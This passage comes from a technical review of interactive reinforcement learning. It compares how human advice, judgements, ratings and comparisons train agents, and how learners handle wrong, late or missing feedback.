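This is good evidence that people preferred one complete system to the other and taught it more successfully, but weaker evidence about the format, because the Newtonian agent also obeyed at once, carried on in the same direction and remembered what it had been told. People attributed their frustration to feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, complicated instructions and slow responses. An agent that accepted directions but followed them only some of the time might have annoyed them just as much. Krening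 and Feigh had earlier found that people were more frustrated when an agent followed advice only with some probability. The critique also passed through sentiment-recognition software trained on film reviews, so the policy shaping agent may have received some comments with the wrong sign.

Other studies with people had similar results. In a 2019 master's thesis, Kircher found that advice worked better than feedback in most experiments with real users. *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 40 people taught a robot in a new version of Sophie's cake-baking task. In one system, the robot indicated what it was about to do and waited two seconds for the teacher to choose something else, treating silence as approval. In the other, people gave rewards after each action and could point out objects to use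 next. The robot learned faster and more safely when people could override it, without placing a high workload on them. Both systems used the same learning algorithm, but the first also let people stop mistakes before they happened.

### Ten judges and ten advisers

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, studied the teachers' behaviour in more detail. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning each taught an agent for one episode of mountain car. Ten pressed a key to agree or disagree with the agent's last action, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1 from it. The other ten pressed a key for left or right, and the agent obeyed. All the students had half a second to respond at each step, but they could adjust this time and stop whenever they liked.

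The group that named actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact rates from the same trial:

| | Judging the last action | Naming the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with advice | 26.9% | 47.3% |
| Share of advice that was correct | 48.5% | 94.9% |

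The 2022 paper concludes that people who name actions are willing to help for longer. But they also advised on a much larger share of steps, so most of the difference seems to come from responding more often rather than staying longer. The difference in rates had a p-value of 0.11, which would not normally count as significant. The researchers set their threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of their results, and gave the small size of the groups as the reason.

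The difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance. The judgements were right 48.5% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would be. Two-thirds of them were positive, although an untrained agent makes many mistakes. If the agent had chosen at random among three actions, only one of them correct each time, random judgements that were two-thirds positive would have been right about 44% of the time.

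Bignold and colleagues suspect that the main cause was delay. If someone presses "left" a step late, the advice is usually still correct, because the car should keep accelerating the same way for many steps, but a late "disagree" is often applied to the wrong action because the agent has already switched. Consistent with this explanation, the recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the track, where the best action changes.

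Unlike TAMER and Real-time COACH, the agent made no correction for reaction time. The result therefore shows that judgements are very unreliable at this speed without that correction, but it doesn't show that people are bad at judging actions. People were much more consistent in Yu and colleagues' button study, which didn't move on from a clip until they had answered.

The experiment did not measure whether either group's agents learned better. Griffith and colleagues' simulations of Advise used only "right" and "wrong" labels, so they provide no evidence about naming actions. But Bignold and colleagues inferred from them that advice leads to faster learning, and describe Advise as an algorithm that asks for a recommended action.

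The 2021 paper did measure learning, using simulated teachers set to the rates in the table. When agents used each piece of advice once and then discarded it, agents with the judging teacher never found the best solution, while agents with the naming teacher learned faster than agents without a teacher. The researchers did not intend this as a comparison of formats, and the simulated judges had the same problem with delay as the human judges.

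The simulations also show that remembering advice can be harmful. An agent that always followed saved recommendations did well for a few episodes, but the 5% that were wrong accumulated until the car could no longer build up enough speed. A second agent followed saved advice 80% of the time at first and less often in each later episode. It learned almost immediately, using an average of 255 pieces of advice per run, compared with about 135,000 for an agent that forgot the advice. Newtonian Action Advice does not phase out saved advice in this way and relies on the teacher to replace bad directions.

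### Saying which way to change

A teacher can also say how an action should change, as in "more to the left", which falls between judging the action and naming the right one. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) calls this relative feedback. It suits actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, because the teacher needs to know the direction of the error but not its size.

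CueLearner trains a neural network to predict the teacher's correction for any state and action. When the agent proposes an action, the network corrects it repeatedly until the changes become very small or it reaches a limit. Early in training, the corrected actions guide the agent in every other episode, while the agent also learns from the task's own reward.

The researchers compared relative feedback with good-or-bad labels and with demonstrations of the right action. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 relative labels cut training by about a third, and the same reduction took five times as many good-or-bad labels. In a navigation task with a simulated four-legged robot, 350 to 500 relative labels were enough, compared with almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels. Demonstrations did about as well as relative feedback in billiards but needed only 50 to 100 labels in navigation, where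 simply heading for the goal works well.

The gap is plausible. In billiards, a shot counted as "good" if it was within 5 degrees of the correct direction, as about 3% of random shots are. Nearly all random shots are therefore labeled "bad", which rules out very few directions, whereas "further clockwise" rules out about half of them.

The teachers in these comparisons were all programs, a trained agent in billiards and a route planner in navigation. Separately, the researchers gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes to train a navigation policy, which then steered a real robot through obstacle courses. This shows that people can give enough relative feedback to train such a policy, but the researchers did not compare it with feedback from people using another format.

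Relative feedback also has trouble with large errors. Rotating a trained robot's sensor readings by 15 degrees cut its success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels brought it back up to 82%. In a very different building with doorways and narrow corridors, the robot succeeded 68% of the time without corrections and 61% when the network could freely change its direction. The route planner reached 93% with the same freedom, so better corrections existed, but the network did not learn them.

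Richer feedback does not always produce better agents. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten tasks, including ratings, demonstrations and corrections by expert programs. Demonstrations worked best in a swimming task, but scores for groups of similar actions generally gave the best results.

### Knowing that a move is bad without knowing a better one

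A person may see that a robot hand is about to drop a cup without knowing which finger it should move. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that even experts cannot provide corrections in every situation. Judging actions at least lets them keep bad ones out of the training data.

In the example with four moves, a teacher who knows only that going left is wrong can always judge that move correctly, but would name the right move only a third of the time by guessing among the other three. A recommendation has to be correct about 76% of the time to give as much information, on average, as a flawless judgement of a random move. The advantage of naming moves therefore depends on how well the teacher knows the task.

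The studies above hardly test this. Bignold and colleagues explained the best solution to both groups before the participants started. Radiation World requires only a few turns, and the programs that taught CueLearner could look up a good action. Koppol and colleagues came closest to a test, because landing a spacecraft takes some skill. People were about as confident in their own landings as in their judgements, but the researchers did not train agents on either.

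Warnell and colleagues' bowling experiment gives the objection some support, since most of the agents came to outplay their trainers. The trainers could evidently recognise good play that they could not produce consistently, although playing also requires quick reactions. Nobody gave the agents action advice, which might have worked just as well.

A system can combine corrections with judgements, and the survey describes the results of doing so as promising. A policy-label algorithm could count "go right" in favour of one move and "wrong" against another. The teacher could then name the right move when they know it, and still reject a wrong one when they don't.

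## Ratings and comparisons of whole stretches of behaviour

People can't practically judge or name single actions when a simulated robot adjusts several joints about 25 times a second, but they can still tell whether it walked well. In another family of methods, people therefore judge a clip, usually a second or two long, or a whole episode. The algorithm fits a reward model to these judgements. The model is usually a neural network that predicts a reward for each action in each state, and a clip's score is the sum of these rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward.

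This is a numeric reading with a high γ, the combination that led Knox and Stone's agents to walk in circles collecting praise. The danger is smaller when people judge new clips throughout training, because the clips will show the agent circling and people can mark them down. Generosity also matters less when people compare clips of equal length, because adding the same bonus to every step raises both totals equally. For the same reason, the comparisons can't rule out such a bonus in the fitted model, where it can still reward dawdling in a task that ends at the goal.

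People judge a clip after it ends, so the algorithm doesn't have to correct for their reaction time, but it still needs to infer which of the clip's 50 or so actions led to the judgement.

### How a judgement becomes a training loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits the data, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Suppose a reward model gives five clips of a robot, A to E, total rewards of 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10. A person who watches B and C prefers B, so the model ranks these two in the wrong order.

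For comparisons, the usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, set out as follows:

P(B preferred to C) = e^(total of B) / (e^(total of B) + e^(total of C))

The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the clip the person chose. Suppose the person chose clip B, but the model's totals are 5 for A and 2 for B. The model then gives B a 5% chance, and the loss is 3.05. If training swapped the two totals, the chance would rise to 95% and the loss would fall to 0.05. When people rate a clip with a number instead, the simplest loss is the squared difference between that number and the clip's total.

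White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a loss for classes such as "bad", "fair" and "good". Their method, RbRL, first rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1, which makes them 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. It then sets the boundaries between classes so that each class contains as many clips as the person put in it. Suppose the person called A and C bad, B and D fair, and E good. With two bad clips, two fair ones and one good one, the boundaries fall at 0.35 and 0.85, halfway between neighbouring totals. For a clip with a rescaled total of x, the probability of a class with lower boundary l and upper boundary u is proportional to

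exp(−k(x − l)(x − u))

where k reflects how reliable the ratings are. The exponent is positive inside the class's range and negative outside it. If k is 10, clip C has a 20% chance of being rated bad, 72% fair and 7% good. The person called it bad, so the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.6, and training pushes C's total down. Had the person called it fair, the loss would have been only 0.3.

The boundaries depend on how often the person uses each class, so someone who calls half the clips "good" gets a wider "good" range than someone who rarely uses the word. RbRL therefore partly follows the categorical reading, although it ultimately produces a reward to maximise.

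### Ratings against comparisons

White and colleagues argue that a comparison conveys only one bit of information and cannot show that both clips are bad. Ratings with more classes can convey more information if people use the classes reliably. In simulations, RbRL with five or six classes did better than comparisons at teaching a two-legged robot to walk. With a four-legged robot, two or three classes did better than comparisons, but adding more made performance worse. They suspect that their evenly spaced class boundaries caused the decline.

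One of the researchers tested different numbers of rating classes, from two to eight, by rating clips of a running robot called Cheetah. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. With only one rater and three runs per setting, this is weak evidence for any particular number, but it fits the idea that people struggle to keep many classes distinct.

The main human study had 20 participants and used only two classes, which had been one of the two worst settings in the researcher's own test. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught a robot to swim, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip.

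On average, ratings did about as well as comparisons for Cheetah and better for the swimmer. One participant's ratings produced a very poor Cheetah agent. When White and colleagues looked only at the three most successful participants in each task, ratings did consistently better, but selecting people by their results makes this less convincing. The backflip had no programmed reward, so the researchers judged the best videos themselves and preferred the one of the agent trained with ratings.

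People gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison involved two clips, so people watched more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute. But a rating with two classes and a comparison of two clips each convey at most one bit, so ratings could provide more information in the same time. The advantage was greatest for Cheetah, where people often had to compare very similar clips.

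Participants also found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, and felt they had done the task better with ratings, but they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Ratings can become less informative as an agent improves. RbRL does not try to distinguish clips within a class, and the agent may eventually produce clips that nearly all belong in the same one. White and colleagues suggest using ratings to learn the broad outline of a task and comparisons to refine it.

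### The same ratings with a different loss

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL, which uses only the order of the classes. At each training step, it takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by their predicted totals and compares the ranks with the ratings. Suppose it draws C (bad), B (fair) and E (good) from the example. Their ratings count as 0, 1 and 2, but their totals of 5, 2 and 10 rank them 1, 0 and 2. The loss is the average squared difference:

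[(1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)²] / 3 = 0.67

If it draws A, D and E, the order is already correct and the loss is 0. R4 uses a smoothed version of ranks because ordinary ranks change in jumps, which leaves no usable gradient for training.

RbRL's loss would pull D's rescaled total from 0.7 towards roughly 0.6, near the middle of the "fair" range, although the person may have thought D was nearly good. R4's loss doesn't move D's total as long as it stays between those of the bad and good clips. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* proves that, if the ratings contain no errors, R4's loss accepts exactly those reward functions that place every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one. The person's own reward function is always among them, whereas RbRL's loss can exclude it. When ratings do contain errors, R4 fits the average rating, so it can still recover the right order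 if better clips get higher ratings on average.

The researchers compared R4 with RbRL and three algorithms that learn from comparisons: PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. The table shows the agents' average final reward over five runs with simulated teachers.

| Task | R4 (ratings) | RbRL (ratings) | PEBBLE (comparisons) | SURF (comparisons) | QPA (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
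| Two-legged robot, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 was best or roughly tied for best in every task. RbRL also learned from ratings, but it beat all three comparison algorithms in only two tasks and lost to all three in two others. Ratings evidently do not guarantee an advantage, and the loss function can matter as much as the feedback format.

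R4 and the other algorithms were not tested under quite the same conditions. R4 had its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own way of choosing clips, although the other algorithms did no better when they used its schedule. Early in training, R4's simulated teacher sorted clips into as many as 17 classes. That provides far more than one bit of information per answer, and most people probably couldn't sort clips into so many classes.

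The study with eight people is a cleaner test of how to read feedback, because R4 and RbRL learned from the same ratings. Seven people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged robot hopping. They chose how many classes to use, and used between 4 and 12. They could add a lower class if they saw something worse, and could skip clips. For each person, the researchers trained five reward models with each algorithm on 100 ratings.

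With the arm, R4's agents averaged −28, compared with −45 for RbRL's. With the hopping robot, they averaged 1,410, compared with 724. Both differences were statistically significant. R4 did not require everyone to use the same scale, which probably helped because the ratings varied so much. In a simulation with a double pendulum, R4 performed about as well with 80% of its ratings moved one class up or down as RbRL did with 10% moved.

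Five participants rated their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The first three people had finished before the researchers added the questionnaire. The ratings suggest that rating clips is easy, but nobody made comparisons in this study, so it doesn't show whether rating is easier than comparing or whether R4 would outperform comparisons when the teachers are human.

### Graded comparisons and other kinds of answer

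People comparing two clips can also say how much better one is. Wilde and colleagues (2021) let people answer on a scale from strongly preferring one behaviour to strongly preferring the other. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, these graded answers worked better than plain choices. Yu and colleagues' 0-to-10 scores differ because people gave them to one robot action at a time. Reward models for language models have also begun to use graded answers.

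Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback and describe each as a choice. In a comparison, the person chooses between two clips. In a demonstration, they choose from every possible behaviour, and in a correction, they choose a change to the clip they have just seen. Ratings fit this description less well, because the clip is fixed and the person chooses a number, whose meaning the designer still has to decide.

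### Simulated and human judges

A simulated judge usually prefers the clip with the higher programmed reward. People's ratings in the R4 study followed that reward less closely, yet agents trained on them did only slightly worse in the reaching task, averaging −28 against −20 in the main test with simulated ratings. The difference is only a rough guide to the effect of human judgement, because the simulated test used equal numbers of clips from each class, while people's ratings were spread very unevenly across the classes.

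Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, report a more striking disagreement. Five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window, with each clip's total programmed reward shown above it to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. The researchers do not report how often this happened, so it may have happened in only a small share of the 400 comparisons.

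The two findings are compatible. The R4 study measured how well the trained agents performed, while Cao and colleagues described disagreements about individual clips. An agent can perform well despite many such disagreements if they mostly concern clips of similar quality. In Cao and colleagues' simulations of a button-pressing task, PEBBLE succeeded 72% of the time with a teacher who made most mistakes on pairs of similar clips. Another algorithm, MRN, succeeded only 16% of the time when a random 10% of answers were reversed, including answers to easy comparisons. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the algorithms differed, but a reversed answer to an easy comparison is clearly more misleading than one about two similar clips.

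Instructions probably also narrowed the gap between human and simulated teachers. Participants in the R4 study learned beforehand that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones, and that staying at the target was better than touching it and leaving. Muslimani and Taylor gave similar advice to 16 people who compared clips of a pendulum or a pole on a cart. In the cart task, their algorithm performed about equally well with human and simulated teachers. Without such advice, people might have disagreed more with the programmed reward.

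An agent judged by the programmed reward can also lose points for doing what people wanted, for example if they prefer a smoother but slower movement. A gap in scores between agents trained by human and simulated teachers can therefore reflect a difference in taste as well as mistakes.

Other studies found that the gap varied by task and stage of training. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), agents learned Atari games from 5,500 human comparisons. In most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. In Qbert, the agent trained by people failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

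In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared simulated feedback with feedback from a crowd on standing, walking and running tasks. Agents performed better with human feedback at the start of training and with simulated feedback at the end. Early on, people may recognise promising attempts that earn little programmed reward, while late in training the differences between attempts may be too small for them to see. Using only comparisons on which people largely agreed made no meaningful difference to the agents' performance.

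*B-Pref* includes simulated teachers with various human-like flaws to make simulations more realistic, but researchers have to choose those flaws in advance.

### What people may be comparing

The Bradley–Terry loss assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, but they may instead be judging whether the agent made good decisions. Suppose one clip shows the robot on the three-by-three board moving left from the square next to its dock, and another shows it moving up from the bottom left corner, towards the dock. Each move loses the robot 1 point, so the totals are equal and the model predicts an even split. Most people would surely prefer the second clip.

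*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people compare regret, meaning how much worse the behaviour is than the best available. Moving away from the dock has a regret of 2 because the robot has to come back, while the move up has a regret of 0. Regret resembles the advantage used in COACH, except that COACH measures behaviour against the agent's current policy instead of the best one.

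In simulations, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in more tasks than the total-reward model, whatever the number of comparisons. Each model learned from answers that followed its own assumptions, so the results show only how well it could work if people's answers also followed them.

In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. For example, whether a clip that ends with a robot approaching a narrow gap looks promising or reckless depends on whether the viewer thinks the robot can get through. The paper's simulations also suggest that people often give less useful feedback when they assume the agent will behave optimally. Judging clips therefore does not remove the problem that COACH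 addresses, because people's judgements may still depend on their beliefs about the agent as well as the behaviour they see.

### How often researchers test with people

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review that found that fewer than half of preference-learning algorithms had been tested on people other than their own developers. The review, part of a paper by Muslimani and Taylor, covers 45 studies from 2012 to 2024. It excludes work on language models, purely theoretical papers and preprint-only papers, so it doesn't show how often language-model researchers use human judges.

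The published list has 22 studies with outside participants and 23 without, with one paper in both groups, so "about half" is a fairer summary than "fewer than half". The 18 studies that reported participant numbers had a median of 19 participants. Only 41% of the studies with human participants included non-experts, and none described participants' backgrounds well enough to show whether the results would apply to other groups.

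Muslimani and Taylor recorded their 16 participants' gender, age, education and experience of computer science, and found no significant differences in their algorithm's performance by any of these. But only 7 people took part in the pendulum task and 12 in the cart task, so the study could have detected only very large differences.

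## Learners built for wrong, late or missing feedback

Feedback can go wrong in four ways. A teacher may sometimes press the wrong button despite knowing the right answer (random error) or misjudge the same moves every time (systematic error). Feedback can also arrive late, so that it seems to be about a different move, or not arrive at all.

Repetition cures random error but not systematic error. Suppose two people judge the same 100 moves several times, and each is right 80% of the time. One presses the wrong button at random. The other misunderstands 20 of the moves and always misjudges them. An agent takes the majority verdict on each move. With five judgements per move, the first person's majority is right with probability

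10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

| Judgements per move | Correct verdicts, random error | Correct verdicts, systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 94 | 80 |
| 15 | More than 99 | 80 |

Repetition also makes the agent more confident in the second person's mistakes. If that person mistakenly labels a good move "wrong" five times, an Advise agent with C set to 0.8 puts the odds against that move at more than 1,000 to 1.

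### Random errors and a limited supply of feedback

In simulations from *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), agents that received good-or-bad feedback on every step learned their tasks completely when fewer than half the labels were wrong. Few people would give feedback that often. In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) tested what happens when feedback runs out. They trained Deep COACH agents with labels from a program, up to 40% of them flipped at random. On cart pole, agents with unlimited feedback still learned, though slowly, when 40% of the labels were flipped. When the number of labels was limited, performance fell sharply and the agents even lost what they had learned.

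The CANDERE-COACH algorithm trains a second network to predict the teacher's label for each state and action, starting from a few dozen labels known to be correct. It keeps the labels that fit the predictions and flips the ones that fit worst. With 30% of labels wrong, it did much better than Deep COACH at cart pole and at landing a simulated spacecraft. At 40%, learning on cart pole became unstable and its landing scores fell short of the threshold for success.

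The algorithm must be given the error rate in advance, and its performance declined when 30% of the starting labels were also wrong. The same filter helped Deep TAMER on cart pole, so its protection against random error does not depend on reading feedback as an advantage.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A filter that looks for inconsistent labels can miss mistakes that are consistent with each other. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME, an algorithm that filters out suspicious comparisons between clips. Their simulated teacher got 10% to 40% of comparisons wrong, either at random or in a pattern, such as making more mistakes when two clips looked alike. Some patterns damaged RIME's performance much more than random errors did, and algorithms with no filter often did better than RIME. But with a two-legged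 robot, RIME performed better with errors linked to the force at the joints than with random ones.

An agent can catch consistent mistakes if it has independent evidence to check them against. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, used the programmed reward. Their algorithm, REPaIR, estimates how far to trust each label on each action in each state. It looks up the highest total reward the agent has earned in any episode containing that action and label, and places it between the lowest and highest such totals on record:

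trust in "good" = (best total with this action − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

trust in "bad" = 1 − the same fraction

REPaIR keeps a label if trust is above an upper threshold, flips it if trust is below a lower one, and otherwise discards it.

REPaIR is better at catching serious mistakes than at preserving fine distinctions. Suppose the robot on the three-by-three board has recorded best totals from −4 to 8, and a person wrongly presses "bad" when it goes right out of the corner. The robot's best game with that move scored 8, so trust in "bad" is 0 and REPaIR flips the label. If the person correctly presses "bad" for going down, the best total is 6 and trust is 1 − 10/12 = 0.17. This falls between the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.35 that the researchers used for policy shaping, so REPaIR discards the label even though it was right.

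In simulation, an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. A program gave correct feedback only in a randomly chosen share of states, so its errors were systematic. The researchers ran control sharing, action biasing and policy shaping at ten fixed levels of trust in the teacher, then added REPaIR with trust fixed at 0.8. The table shows the share of the ten settings that REPaIR significantly beat, then the share that significantly beat REPaIR.

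| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% / 20% | 70% / 20% | 50% / 40% |
| 20% | 70% / 20% | 70% / 10% | 60% / 0% |
| 40% | 80% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 60% | 0% / 40% | 30% / 40% | 50% / 30% |
| 80% | 0% / 40% | 30% / 30% | 50% / 20% |
| 100% | 30% / 50% | 10% / 60% | 60% / 30% |

REPaIR helped most when the feedback was mostly but not entirely wrong. It outperformed Q-learning without a teacher when at least 60% of states had correct feedback with action biasing and policy shaping, and when at least 80% did with control sharing. The best results came from fixed settings that matched the true quality of the feedback, so REPaIR is mainly useful to a designer who doesn't know that quality. The percentages also make REPaIR look somewhat better than it is, because the ten settings included very low trust levels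 that few designers would choose for a teacher they expected to help.

In a test on a real robot arm, an object detector gave the feedback instead of a person, approving moves that brought the gripper closer to a cup. The arm completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of positions, so the detector tended to fail in the same places. Policy shaping with REPaIR scored 1,788 on the researchers' measure of total learning, against 1,680 for policy shaping with C at 0.8 and 1,027 with C at 0.2. With five runs each, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44).

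### Late feedback and feedback that stops

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, concentrated on delayed and missing feedback. Their algorithm trains one network to predict the game's reward and another, as in Deep TAMER, to predict the person's feedback. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two predictions, a form of action biasing. The weight on the person's feedback halves about every 6,900 steps. The algorithm relies on this fading weight to limit the harm from bad feedback and does not estimate how good the teacher is. To allow for delay, it applies each piece of feedback to several recent actions.

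Arakawa and colleagues tested learners in two small grid games, a maze and a taxi task, where a program praised moves that reduced the distance to the goal and criticised the rest. They delayed this feedback by up to two steps, left some of it out, and in some runs stopped it after 30 episodes. In the maze, ordinary reward shaping learned faster than an agent that received no feedback when feedback was immediate, but not when it was delayed. All the methods that used feedback learned more slowly when it was rare, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. Once feedback stopped, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the game's reward.

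These results show that it helps to have a second source of information and to allow for delay. They are weaker evidence about how to read feedback, because the reward-shaping agent treated every press as immediate. The program also ignored walls when it measured distance, so it would have criticised a necessary detour. The researchers did not study this systematic error. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* questions whether such feedback represents people, who praise too much and change their standards as the agent learns.

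Arakawa and colleagues also had a toy car learn a real maze from a person's facial expressions. The software counted a happy face as +1 and an angry, disgusted or sad one as −1, and got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The car learned the maze, but the demonstration had no comparison group.

People sometimes delay feedback on purpose, so correcting for reaction time is not enough. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies experts who take over when an agent makes mistakes. If an expert takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. Experts may also wait longer as they come to trust the agent. The paper's algorithm compares stretches of behaviour that led to an intervention with stretches that did not, and uses the expert's own account of how late each intervention was. It then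 penalises the earlier actions that seem to have made the intervention necessary, which reduced crashes in driving simulations. Pressing a "bad" button late could hide the original mistake in the same way, although the study did not test buttons.

### The same noisy labels read in two ways

DQN-TAMER reads feedback as a number. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, compared it with Deep Policy Shaping (DPS), which reads the same feedback as policy labels. DPS replaces Advise's table of counts with a neural network, so a label in one state affects the agent's beliefs about similar states. The network estimates y, the probability that an action is optimal. After a "right" label, its loss is

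−ln[yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)]

and after a "wrong" label, C and 1 − C swap places. The designer supplies C. Suppose the network is 90% sure that a move is optimal and the teacher calls it wrong. With C at 0.6, that label pulls the estimate down only about a twentieth as hard as it would with C at 1. DPS then multiplies the network's probabilities by the agent's own policy, as Advise does, but makes them fade towards 50% over time.

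The agents controlled a simulated two-jointed arm and earned reward only when the arm was very close to a target. A program labelled every tenth action for the first 10,000 steps, and the researchers flipped some labels at random. They gave DPS the true error rate. The table shows total reward during training relative to that of the same kind of learner without a teacher, first averaged over 100 random choices of settings and then for the best of ten.

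| Correct labels | DPS, average | DQN-TAMER, average | DPS, best | DQN-TAMER, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% | +35% | +25% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% | +15% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% | +6% | +11% |

The averages are more informative for human teaching, since a designer can't ask a person to repeat a session ten times to test different settings. On average, DPS significantly outperformed DQN-TAMER only when every label was correct. With 60% of labels correct, DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than having no teacher, while DPS was not clearly better or worse than DQN-TAMER or no teacher. The best-of-ten scores are less reliable. DQN-TAMER's was higher with 60% of labels correct than with 75%, probably because of a lucky choice of settings.

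The results modestly favour policy labels when settings are untuned. But DPS was given the error rate and DQN-TAMER was not, much as Advise was given C in the 2013 experiments. The study also used only simulated teachers, whose errors were random, as DPS assumes.

### Choosing a method during learning

A designer who doesn't know which method will suit a teacher can let the agent try several. In their 2018 study, Yu and colleagues built an agent that chooses among action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping and Q augmentation at the start of each game. Each method has a score, w, and the agent is more likely to choose methods with higher scores. After a game with total reward R, every method's score changes:

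w ← w + τ × s × (R − w)

Here τ is a step size and s is the method's share of the credit, which depends on how likely that method would have been to make the same moves. One game can therefore update the scores of methods the agent did not use.

In Pac-Man with a simulated teacher, the adaptive agent's advantage depended on L and C. When the teacher advised on every step with a C of 0.55, the agent did slightly better than action biasing and control sharing. At a C of 0.8, it learned clearly faster than the other methods when L was 0.1, but all the methods performed about equally when L was 0.01 because advice was so rare.

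On cart pole, all four separate methods beat Q-learning when advice was very rare (L = 0.01) but usually right (C = 0.8). When advice was constant but right only slightly more than half the time (C = 0.51), reward shaping did slightly better than Q-learning, whereas with random advice it had done far worse. Frequent errors did the most harm to methods that act directly on the agent's choices, which had been the most successful in Knox and Stone's tests.

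All four of these methods use the advice, so choosing among them cannot protect an agent from a useless teacher. In another simulation, Yu and colleagues added plain Q-learning as a fifth option and made the other four give wrong guidance from the 200th game on. The agent detected the change and adapted.

The ten volunteers whose agents beat the oracle's in Pac-Man tried these methods on both tasks. In Pac-Man, the adaptive agent did best, and for most of training it chose action biasing far more often than any other method. By the end it chose all four about equally, probably because the researchers had reduced the influence of advice to almost nothing, so the methods barely differed. On cart pole, it chose all four about equally throughout, and each method on its own did only slightly better than Q-learning. The researchers suggest that people found continuous movement harder to judge and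 made more errors as a result.

In Pac-Man, advice given early in training was far more effective than the same kind of advice spread throughout training or given late. A teacher who loses interest after a good start may therefore do little harm, if the agent can keep learning from a programmed reward.

### Feedback that people volunteer or give on request

In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, asking people for feedback, an obvious remedy for silence, produced a poorer guide to how safe they felt than the feedback others volunteered. Participants sorted crates by colour while a robot carried crates around them, and gave a thumbs up or down on whether it had kept enough distance. One group was prompted for feedback after every third crate, while the other volunteered it. Of the 48 people who finished, the researchers excluded four who had given no feedback, leaving 23 who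 volunteered feedback and 21 who answered prompts.

| | Volunteered | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of responses | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share positive | 78% | 93% |
| Change in the odds of a thumbs up for each extra unit of perceived safety | × 2.9 | × 1.07 |

The two relationships differed by 1.0 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.13 to 1.9), so the size of the advantage for volunteered feedback is very uncertain. Prompts produced more responses without clearly increasing workload.

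The evidence on physical danger is weaker. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that volunteered feedback was also more sensitive to the robot coming too close, but the interval for that difference includes zero (−0.01 to 0.35). The estimate is also in the opposite direction, since a closer approach made a thumbs up slightly less likely only when the system had asked for feedback.

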